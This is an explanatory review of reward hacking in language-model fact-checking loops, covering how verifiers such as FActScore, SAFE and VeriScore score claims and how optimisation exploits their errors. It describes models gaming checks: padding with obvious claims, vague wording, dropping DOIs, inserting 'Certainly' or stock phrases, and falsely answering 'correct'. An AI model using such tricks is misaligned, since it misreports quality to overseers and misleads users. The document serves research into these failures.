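# Reward hacking in self-correction and fact-checking loops: how language models come to satisfy a verifier without becoming more truthful

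## How a draft-check-revise loop works

Large language models write fluent text that mixes true and false statements. Researchers call the false or unsupported ones hallucinations. A common remedy is a draft-check-revise loop, in which a language model writes a draft, an automatic procedure checks the statements in it, and the model revises the draft based on the results. Developers also use this kind of check in training, where a good verdict makes the model more likely to write similar text in future.

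The model that writes and revises the text is the generator. The procedure that checks the text is the verifier, and its score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the truthfulness and usefulness that people want. A system optimized to raise the score may do little to improve either.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Clara Venning, an invented marine biologist. The generator drafts: "Clara Venning was a Scottish marine biologist. She was born in Aberdeen in 1921 and studied at the University of Glasgow. In 1958 she described a new species of deep-sea coral. She won the Darwin Medal in 1964 and died in 1990. Her patience was legendary."

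Before the verifier can check the draft, an extractor splits it into claims, which are single statements that can each be true or false. This draft contains eight: her nationality, her profession, her birthplace, her birth year, her university, the coral, the medal and the year of her death. The remark about her patience is an opinion, so a careful extractor leaves it out. Sentences are too coarse a unit because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

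Next the verifier searches for evidence on each claim. Suppose it finds an obituary that supports six of the claims, contradicts the birth year by giving 1923, and mentions an honorary doctorate in 1964 but no medal. The generator then receives its draft with a note on the two problems and writes a new version. In the best case, it changes 1921 to 1923 and replaces the medal with the doctorate. Each change is a correction, meaning that it replaces a false claim with a specific true one.

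Factual precision, the most common score in this field, is the number of supported claims divided by the number of extracted claims. Six of the draft's eight claims are supported, so its factual precision is 75%. The corrected version scores 100%, but so does a version that deletes the two faulty claims or keeps only the first sentence. Min and colleagues warned of this when they introduced the measure, and recommended reporting the number of facts and the refusal rate alongside it.

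A later score, F1@K, adds recall and takes its harmonic mean with precision. Recall here is the number of supported claims (the text's detail level) divided by a target K, capped at 1. With K set to eight, the four versions of the biography compare as follows.

| Version | Claims | Supported | Factual precision | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 8 | 6 | 75% | 0.75 |
| Both errors corrected | 8 | 8 | 100% | 1.00 |
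| Both errors deleted | 6 | 6 | 100% | 0.86 |
| First sentence only | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.40 |

The second score separates the versions, though only by counting. Eight supported claims about coral in general would earn the same 1.00.

### What can serve as a verifier

Loops for long factual texts usually use a search-based claim checker, and three of these recur throughout the research. The automatic version of FActScore uses a language model to split a biography into short "atomic" facts, retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact, and asks a language model whether the fact is true given those passages. Human annotators did the same job for about $4 per biography and gave ChatGPT a score of 58%. The best automatic variants came within two percentage points of the human scores, though the best variant depended on the model being tested.

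SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks facts against the open web instead of Wikipedia. According to *PASS-FC* (2025), it splits a response into self-contained facts, discards those irrelevant to the user's question, and has a language model check the rest by writing repeated Google queries and reasoning about the results. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports five queries per fact.

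Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that FActScore and SAFE extract every statement, including those nobody could check, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV." Their tool, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and reads each sentence with its neighbours so that it can replace "she" with "Clara Venning". It then uses each claim as a search query and has a language model compare the claim with up to ten results. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. It also needs fewer searches. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, measured about 19 per text for VeriScore, 36 for FActScore and 107 for SAFE. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

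VeriScore classes a claim as "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or are inconclusive. Song and colleagues merged these two categories because, when they had people label 320 claims against search results, 55% were supported, under 3% were contradicted and the remaining 42% were inconclusive. An unsupported claim is therefore usually one for which the search found no adequate evidence, and a true but obscure statement lowers the generator's score as much as an invented one.

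Natural language inference classifiers keep the distinction by labelling a piece of evidence as entailing a claim, contradicting it, or neutral on it. The Venning obituary entails the claim about the University of Glasgow, contradicts the one about 1921, and is neutral on the one about the medal. *FARCA* (2026) turns this into a training signal. Its verifier gives each claim a support score h between 0 and 1, and the method rescales it to 2h − 1, so that full support becomes +1, a neutral result becomes 0, and a clear contradiction becomes −1. *FARCA* then weights each score by how much the verdict depends on the key evidence, which it treats as a sign of reliability.

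A general-purpose language model can also act as the verifier if it gets a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) includes a rubric that a model uses to rate each claim from 1 ("Clearly incorrect or hallucinated") to 5 ("Fully correct, precise, and up-to-date"). Rubrics can cover tone, relevance or completeness as easily as truth. However, the judging model may base its verdict on its own memory, and it can hallucinate too.

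Mathematics and programming allow exact checks. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, and a unit test runs a program to see whether it gives the required output. There is no comparable check for a biography. Even exact checks cover only what they test. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that compares final answers will pass a right answer even if the reasoning before it is invented.

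The last kind of verifier is a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a sentence is true from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the sentence. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews work in which trained probes could distinguish true statements from false ones, and some of the directions they found in the activations also worked on other controlled datasets. Probes don't need a search engine, and their predictions can also be used as a reward for training.

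### Feedback, filter, reward

The loop in the Venning example adds the verdict to the generator's prompt as feedback, without changing the model itself. Three systems from 2022 and 2023 established this pattern. They are now dated, but later work still uses parts of them.

In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) had a language model write search queries about a finished text, retrieve evidence, check the text against it, and edit only where the two disagreed. In one example, a passage says that airflow switches between the nostrils every 45 minutes. The search finds an article that gives about two hours, and the model changes only that figure. They scored each revision on how well it preserved the original as well as how well the evidence supported it, because an editor could otherwise get full marks by pasting in any retrieved document.

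*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses no outside evidence. One model writes a draft, then criticises and rewrites it up to four times. This worked well on tasks where quality is a matter of taste or coverage. For example, people and automatic judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue responses by a wide margin. In mathematics it made almost no difference, with GPT-4's score rising from 92.9% to 93.1%. The feedback limited the gains, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics problems was that everything looked good.

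*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which the model drafts an answer, writes verification questions about it, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. In the better variants, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft, so it cannot copy its own mistakes. The method relies on the model being more accurate when it answers individual questions than when it writes a list. When the model listed, say, politicians born in a given city, about 17% of the names were right, but when asked about each person separately, it answered correctly about 70% of the time. On biographies, the best variant raised the FActScore from 55.9 to 71.4, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying the score by the number of facts gives roughly nine supported facts per biography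 both before and after. The improvement is real, but it came almost entirely from dropping unsupported facts. Huang notes that all such self-checks are limited because the model checks its answer against the same knowledge it used to write it.

Commercial products in 2026 use loops of this kind. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced a research assistant in which one model plans and drafts a report and a second reviews it. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a grader that checks an agent's work against a rubric and returns the failed criteria for another attempt. The grader has its own context window, the text available to a model at one time, so it has no access to the writer's reasoning. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026)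 describes a method that builds on Chain-of-Verification. The method answers the verification questions from retrieved documents, retrieves more when its confidence is low, and flags for the user anything it still cannot verify.

A verdict can also work as a filter. In best-of-n sampling, the generator writes n answers to the same question, the verifier scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* to choose training examples for the model to imitate. They sampled ten responses per question, scored each with VeriScore, and kept the one with the highest factual precision.

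The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the verifier's scores change the model's weights. Most studies of factuality rewards use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a mathematics model. For each question, the generator writes a group of answers (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and a reward model or verifier scores each one. Training uses the group's average score as a baseline, making answers above it more probable and answers below it less probable, in proportion to their distance from it. A penalty term keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

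Suppose the four versions of the Venning biography form such a group, with factual precision as the only reward. The average is 0.9375. The uncorrected draft scores 0.1875 below it and the other three each score 0.0625 above it, so training reinforces the one-sentence stub as much as the full and correct biography. If every sampled answer scores 100% at a later stage, all the differences are zero and the verdicts provide no further training signal. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out this property of GRPO for problems that all or none of the samples solve. If the model is writing only stubs by then, this reward will not train it to restore the detail.

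The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response, which was too slow for this use because GRPO needs a score for every sample at every step. Chen and colleagues rebuilt it to run its searches and model calls in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds.

### Reward hacking and ordinary verifier error

Reward hacking occurs when a proxy reward rises without a matching rise in what it was meant to measure, which may even fall. Wang and colleagues use a somewhat stricter definition, in which optimisation systematically shifts probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy, r̃, while the true objective, r*, gets worse. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The first, wider definition also covers cases where the score rises but truthfulness stays the same, which is common in fact-checking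 loops.

Whether something counts as a hack depends on what the check was for. The one-sentence biography is a success if the only aim is to avoid false statements, but it is nearly useless to a user who wanted to learn about Clara Venning, even though its score has risen. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with factual precision as the target, it learned to write much shorter and less detailed responses.

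All verifiers make mistakes. The most important kind here is the false acceptance, in which the verifier passes a false or unsupported claim. Zheng and colleagues measured how often this happens on a human-labeled benchmark and found that FActScore passed 47% of the unsupported claims, VeriScore 50% and SAFE 66%. These errors alone are not reward hacking, because no model had been trained and no text selected to exploit them.

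Optimisation can make a verifier's errors turn up more often in the output. Suppose a verifier misses one false claim in ten, and every draft the generator writes contains exactly one false claim. A single draft then has a 10% chance of getting a perfect score. If the system writes ten drafts and keeps the best-scoring one, and the misses are independent, the chance that it keeps a false draft with a perfect score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though the verifier is as accurate as before. Reinforcement learning goes further than filtering because it also makes the generator more likely to produce such drafts.

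None of this requires the model to intend anything. Neither definition mentions a wish to deceive or a representation of the verifier inside the generator. The ten-draft example works just as well with a generator that writes at random and has no information about the verifier. Wang and colleagues discuss models that come to treat the evaluator as an object to manipulate, but that is a further, more specific finding.

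## Why optimisation finds the verifier's mistakes

The ten-draft example assumed that every draft contained exactly one false claim. Real questions vary in difficulty, and a model that answers some easily may be unable to answer others. This makes retrying riskier, because the questions the model retries many times are mostly ones it cannot answer.

### Retrying until the check passes

Suppose a model attempts 100 questions. On 60 of them, each attempt is right with probability 0.8, and on the other 40, every attempt is wrong. The verifier passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system retries each question until an answer passes or the attempts run out.

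With one attempt per question, the answerable questions produce 60 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 43.2 right answers that pass and 60 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.2 wrong ones that pass. The unanswerable questions add 40 × 0.1 = 4 more wrong answers. In total 48.4 answers pass, and 43.2 of them, or 89%, are right.

With up to ten attempts per question, the system accepts an answer to practically all 60 answerable questions, because each attempt passes with probability 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Of these answers, 0.72/0.74, or 97.3%, are right, which makes 58.4 right answers and 1.6 wrong ones. On an unanswerable question, at least one of ten wrong answers passes 65% of the time, as in the ten-draft example, which adds 26.1 wrong answers. The system now accepts 86.1 answers in total, and only 68% of them are right.

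| Attempts allowed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2 | 5.2 | 89% |
| 2 | 54.4 | 9.1 | 86% |
| 5 | 58.3 | 18.0 | 76% |
| 10 | 58.4 | 27.7 | 68% |
| Unlimited | 58.4 | 41.6 | 58% |

This result depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. If every attempt at each of the 100 questions had a 48% chance of being right, average accuracy would be the same, and 89% of the answers accepted after one attempt would again be right. The figure would also be 89% with ten attempts, because an accepted answer would be equally likely to be right whichever attempt produced it. In the mixed case, answers to the easy questions are accepted early, so the later attempts are mostly at questions the model can't answer.

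The calculation also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of fooling the verifier. If the model repeats its wrong answer and the verifier repeats its verdict, further attempts change nothing. Prompting the model for a different answer after each rejection makes this less likely.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real programs. They sampled at least 200 solutions per task on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used its original unit tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs with a much larger hidden set of tests. The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts. The tasks fell into an easy cluster and a hard one, and most of the false acceptances that came after many attempts were on the hard tasks.

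Stroebl and colleagues also set a penalty for errors. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even ignoring the computation used. (In the example above, it would be one.) For some models the best number was zero. False acceptances rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and slowly for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain why.

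They concluded that retrying cannot make a weak model as accurate as a strong one, because more of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. But although a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, each one is more likely to pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weak generator's errors but only 17% of a strong one's.

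### Overoptimisation curves

Retrying is a mild form of optimisation. To study the effects of stronger optimisation, researchers have to track the true quality of the output as well as the proxy reward, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human raters. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller proxy models on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy while recording both the proxy and gold scores.

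The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. In the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

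For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the distance is its square root. Ten samples give a distance of about 1.2 and a thousand give about 2.4, so a hundredfold increase in samples only doubles the distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more training data both delayed the decline. A penalty on the KL divergence, like the one in GRPO, only stopped the model earlier on the same curve, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

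They attributed the downturn in the curve to answers unlike any the proxy had learned from, where its errors take a consistent direction. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. If the proxy were just the true score plus independent noise, selecting for a high proxy score would select partly for lucky noise. The true score would still rise, but more slowly than the proxy. If the noise varied as much as the true score, about half of each point gained on the proxy would be real.

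*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in these methods and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) assumes this rise and fall and studies how far a developer can safely optimise with a given number of human comparisons. All three works concern learned models of preference, so their constants do not apply to a search-based claim checker.

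### Random and systematic error

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, draw the same distinction for verifiers that give a pass or fail. Random errors depend only on whether the answer is right, while systematic errors also depend on the question or on other features of the answer, such as a particular word or format.

Whether a verifier's errors are random or systematic matters because training samples and scores answers many times. Suppose GRPO samples 64 answers to a question the model cannot answer, and the verifier passes 10% of wrong answers. About six pass, score above the group's average and become more probable. If the errors are random, different answers pass at each step and the changes largely cancel over time, but if the verifier passes every answer that contains a certain phrase, each step makes that phrase more probable.

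Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the mathematics of the random case. Their central quantity is Youden's index, J, the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. The verifier in the retry example has J = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. GRPO's group baseline removes whatever right and wrong answers earn alike and leaves a difference proportional to J. If p is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, then under GRPO

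dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is negative, they take over, and at zero the model drifts. Noise changes only the speed, so training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. Experiments on Python tasks with artificial noise showed the predicted change of direction at J = 0.

By this standard even a poor fact-checker could be good enough. VeriScore passed half of the unsupported claims in the benchmark described earlier, but its J is still positive if it passes more than half of the supported ones.

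The theory describes where training ends up if it runs long enough, but real runs stop sooner. Gupta and Joshi report that in the code experiments, models trained with J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with a clean verifier. The theory also assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. When the model cannot answer a question, p is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so the theory predicts no change. But a verifier that passes some kinds of wrong answer more often than others can still shift the model's answers to that question.

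Egashira and colleagues tested this by planting errors in an exact verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors delayed learning but hardly affected final accuracy. Most systematic false rejections, which the models learned to avoid, had the same effect. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese, and another inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

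Systematic false acceptances did more damage. When a verifier passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model's accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under clean training. The model put the word at the start of otherwise normal arithmetic. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model also learned to write code and invent its output.

The researchers measured this with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the answers that contain it. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, while common triggers with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value mostly disappeared before the model could exploit them.

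The verifier's error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the true sum, above or below it. Halving the accepted range so that it lay on only one side lowered the initial error rate but gave worse results. This was probably because the remaining errors all pushed the model in the same direction.

### The 2026 dispute over noisy rewards

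These planted errors were artificial, and studies published in 2026 reached apparently opposite conclusions about how much verifier error matters in practice. The study with the most optimistic title, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python tasks and flipped some of the unit-test results. With 20% noise, the model's score stayed within one percentage point of its score after clean training, and with 30% noise, within about two. The uncertainty is larger than those gaps, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

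That result applies to an unusually mild kind of noise, which flips the verdicts on a whole group of answers at once. The training step is reversed with probability p and otherwise unchanged, so on average it keeps 1 − 2p of its strength. In a small number of runs, flipping 10% of the verdicts answer by answer lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while flipping whole groups at the same rate lowered it only to 0.891.

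Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language-model judges. The model reached a best score of 0.871 when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's own rating kept rising, as in the overoptimisation curves. They did only one training run per judge, and they say their results do not show robustness to persistent biases.

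At the other extreme, Zhu and Kang called noisy data "destructive" in the title of a 2026 paper. Gupta and Joshi trace the disagreement to the kind of noise. When Zhu and Kang replaced 10% of the reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced, accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points. When they replaced all of them, it fell by 9.8 points. Lv and colleagues instead flipped the rewards on a random 40% of questions, which lowered accuracy on one benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In the same study, however, a Llama model collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were flipped.

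Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring errors in coding tests. After preregistering his main analyses, he trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from about a hundred newer tests per task. The original tests passed many wrong programs, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Yet on new tasks the two copies' scores differed by only 0.20 points, and with 95% confidence the copy trained on the newer tests led by no more than 0.75 points.

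Part of the inflated reward came from programs with real bugs. An audit of all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones found that 48% were definitely wrong. But their share did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang concludes that training probably selected existing mistakes rather than teaching the model new ways to exploit the tests. The finding covers short training runs on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

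Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that whether an error spreads depends on how many questions share it, which may explain why the planted errors spread and these natural ones did not. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications, with a verifier that accepted one particular wrong answer to each. When each question had a different accepted wrong answer, these answers fell from about 13% of rewarded answers before training to 2.5% after. When all 64 questions shared the same one, it made up 16% of rewarded answers after training. All the questions update the same weights, so rejecting a wrong answer on one question makes it less likely on the others, and accepting it makes it more likely.

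The increase to 16% was within the margin of error, and at higher learning rates even the unshared errors grew. However, widely shared errors tended to grow more at every learning rate at which training was stable. Two fixes that removed the same number of verifier errors led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart, depending on whether they removed the mistakes that the model repeated across questions.

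This account fits the other results. A gap in the tests for one programming task helps a model only on that task, while "python" earned a reward on every sum. Gupta and Joshi describe a naturally occurring example of the broader kind, in which a language-model judge overrated outputs that began with certain phrases and the generator came to begin 94% of its outputs with "Thought Process:".

Fact-checking loops probably contain both kinds of error. A wrong date on one web page can help a model on only a few questions, whereas a verifier's leniency towards vague wording can help on every topic. Nobody has tested this directly, and the evidence comes from a narrow range of systems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used the Qwen family, and most used mathematical tasks.

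### When a safe answer competes with a risky one

Reward can favour an output that always passes even when the verifier judges the alternatives correctly. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model that must decide whether a program is correct. The verdict "correct" earns a reward of b without being checked. The verdict "buggy" earns r, but only if the model also supplies an input on which the program fails. On a buggy program, the model can therefore always earn b by falsely answering "correct". If it finds a failing input with probability p, the honest verdict earns more on average only when pr is greater than b.

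The experiments largely agreed. No run that started with pr/b above 1 ended in constant bluffing, while most runs well below 1 did. Just below 1, a model trained with a real checker could still recover, because practice raised its success rate. In a logic task at pr/b = 0.95, all four runs with a real checker recovered, reaching 68% to 85% honest verdicts. All four runs with a random reward of the same initial average collapsed, because getting better at the task did not increase their reward.

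Models face a similar choice between precise and vague claims. A specific date and a vague period each count as one supported claim if they pass, so b and r are equal and the ratio is p. If the vague version always passes, a model that sometimes gets the date wrong gets more reward by being vague. A larger reward for specific claims would reduce this advantage, but Bottman and Oblomkov found that too large a bonus can also cause errors. At a ratio of 3, their models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

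### What written feedback adds

The studies above used rewards or filters, which give the generator only a score. A revision loop usually also returns a written note, which makes the search for a passing text much shorter. In the biography of Clara Venning, two of eight claims failed. A score of 75% shows that something is wrong but not where, so a change to a randomly chosen claim has a one-in-four chance of touching a faulty one. The note "no evidence that she won the Darwin Medal" identifies the faulty phrase.

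The easiest response is usually to change that phrase. The generator can delete it, or write that Venning "received recognition for her work", which the honorary doctorate in her obituary would support. Finding out what happened in 1964 takes more work and brings no extra reward. Wang and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of proxy rewards, which give many different outputs the same score, so the optimiser can settle on whichever is easiest to produce.

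The content of the note therefore matters. If it quotes the obituary's birth year of 1923, the generator can copy the right date as easily as it can delete the wrong one. But a verifier can offer a replacement only when it has found contradicting evidence, which was rare in the labelled sample behind VeriScore. Most notes from such a verifier would report only that it found no support for a claim, so the generator could delete the claim but would have no correction to copy.

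## Where automatic fact-checkers go wrong

A verifier's feedback helps the generator only if the verdict behind it is right. A search-based claim checker splits the text into claims, searches for evidence on each, judges each claim against that evidence, and averages the verdicts. Each step can fail in its own way, and any one failure can let a bad text pass.

Researchers found most of the known faults by constructing texts to fool a verifier. Such a test shows that the verifier would reward a certain kind of text, but not that a generator would learn to write it. A few faults have also appeared in models' ordinary writing or after training against a verifier, and these are more likely to matter in a working loop.

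### Splitting the text into claims

Factual precision gives every supported claim the same credit, so adding claims that nobody would dispute can raise a text's score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would score 100%. To measure the effect, they wrote two short texts about each of five people, one stating the obvious and one repeating easy facts. They had a language model imitate these texts for hundreds of other people. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the much smaller GPT-2 to write in the same two styles, so the models were taught the trick rather than discovering it themselves.

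CORE, a proposed remedy, filters the list of claims before the verifier checks them. It drops any claim that follows from a few statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "she is a person" or "she is famous". A classifier estimates the probability of each claim given these statements, and the claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so surprising claims weigh more. From the remaining claims, CORE selects the set with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another and at least a minimum share follow from the text. The minimum is there because extractors sometimes add claims that the text doesn't make.

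Suppose a text yields the claims that Clara Venning was a marine biologist, a scientist and a person, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.02 and 1. Their weights are 6.9, 3.9 and 0. The first claim implies the other two, so CORE keeps only the first. If Venning had been a chemist, ordinary factual precision would be 67%, because two of the three claims are true, but CORE would give zero. The same method also handles texts that assert every alternative. If a text states that a coin landed both heads and tails, CORE checks the combined claim, which is false, instead of giving half credit for the true one.

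The table gives the average factual precision of the biographies, in per cent, with and without the filter.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE | SAFE with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Mistral, obvious | 83.0 | 36.2 | 84.8 | 29.6 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-2, obvious | 82.2 | 0.7 | 70.3 | 0.4 |
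| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 | 36.0 | 4.4 |

Repetition did not help GPT-2 much, probably because a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before it can repeat it. In a second test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified versions got higher FActScores than the originals, but this never happened when CORE was used.

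CORE can also lower the scores of honest texts. On medical questions, it cut the SAFE score of Mistral's ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. The answers may have contained a lot of padding, or CORE may have removed claims a reader would want.

Claim extraction is also unstable. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half. Two of the researchers labelled 300 of the extracted claims by hand, and both judged that 24 were not claims.

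An extractor can also split text into too few claims. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to split sentences into claims. A verifier then checked the claims, and the reward was higher when the verifier's overall verdict matched the sentence's known label. When trained with only this reward and another for correct formatting, the model came to produce fewer and coarser claims. The average fell from 2.0 to 1.5 claims per text on biographies, which resembled the training data, and from 5.1 to 3.4 on FELM, a set of general-knowledge answers.

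The coarser claims raised the verifier's macro-F1 from 67.5 to 72.7 on the biographies but lowered it from 68.6 to 64.9 on FELM. Macro-F1 is an accuracy score that gives supported and unsupported texts equal weight. The splitter had adapted to how one verifier behaves on one kind of text. It could not gain by getting false claims accepted, because the reward depended on correct labels. Magomere and colleagues got finer claims by first training the model on examples from a larger one and adding a reward for claim quality. This raised the FELM score to 67.2, still slightly below the untrained model's score.

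They also tested DyDecomp, an earlier method that trains a model to decide when to split a text, using the verifier's confidence as the reward. It hardly split the texts, averaging 1.7 claims each. When it was used on a set of long chatbot answers, the verifier accepted 94% of the supported answers and 92% of the unsupported ones. A search on a whole paragraph is unlikely to find the evidence against one detail in it.

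### Finding evidence

The verdict on a claim also depends on which source the verifier uses. Amatya and colleagues took biographies that VeriScore had checked by web search and rechecked the same texts against the subject's Wikipedia article. Factual precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length, and the ranking of the models changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported.

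In a hand-labelled sample, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. This implies that it accepted roughly 5% of unsupported claims, far fewer than the 50% on the human-labelled benchmark described earlier. However, these figures cover only claims on which both annotators agreed, which are probably easier. The annotators also counted a claim as unsupported when the evidence did not settle it, so the sample mainly tests how well VeriScore reads its evidence. If a model were trained on VeriScore's verdicts, the wrong rejections would favour well-documented facts over obscure ones.

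A verifier can also check for the wrong thing. A citation supports a claim only if the cited paper exists and contains the relevant finding, and the first condition is much easier for a program to check. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford, trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with references and rewarded it for references that exist. The verifier looks up each reference in two large indexes of scholarly papers and accepts it if the title, authors and year match closely enough. The reward is the number of valid references minus twice the number of invalid ones, divided by the total, with a small deduction for uncited sentences. An answer with no references gets −1. The reward is positive only if more than two thirds of the references are valid.

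In a test on 47 references, the verifier accepted 35, none of them invented. At most 12 of the 47 were therefore invented, which is too few to rule out that the verifier accepts 10% of invented papers. After training, the share of references that failed the check fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. Goyal looked for duplicated references, references reused across questions and other signs of gaming, and found none.

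The model did change what it cited, though. It mentioned the *New England Journal of Medicine* more often, and the share of references with a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to the paper, fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal explains that a made-up DOI can lead to a different paper and fail the check. Omitting the DOI avoids that risk but leaves the reader without a link. The reward also has no penalty for citing a real paper on the wrong topic. On a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model had cited a study on that subject, while the trained one cited better-known work on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia.

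This is one small study, with 40 test questions, one training run per set-up and no general measure of relevance. The reward also fell most on the cannabidiol question, so citing famous papers did not raise it there. Goyal treats those citations as a side effect of a habit that raised the reward on most other questions.

### Judging the claim

Once the verifier has a claim and some evidence, it has to compare them. AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval are models trained to score how well a text agrees with a source document, and SummaC does the same with a natural language inference classifier. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether phrases with no factual content could raise these scores. They looked for word pairs common in high-scoring summaries and settled on the fragment "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence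 asserting that the summary follows from the document.

The stock phrases scored more than 0.2 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the real summaries they replaced. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as when people corrected the summary's factual errors. A loop that used one of these scores could therefore improve its score as much by adding a stock phrase as by making a correction. Adding a random sentence copied from the source also raised most of the scores, often by as much as a correction did.

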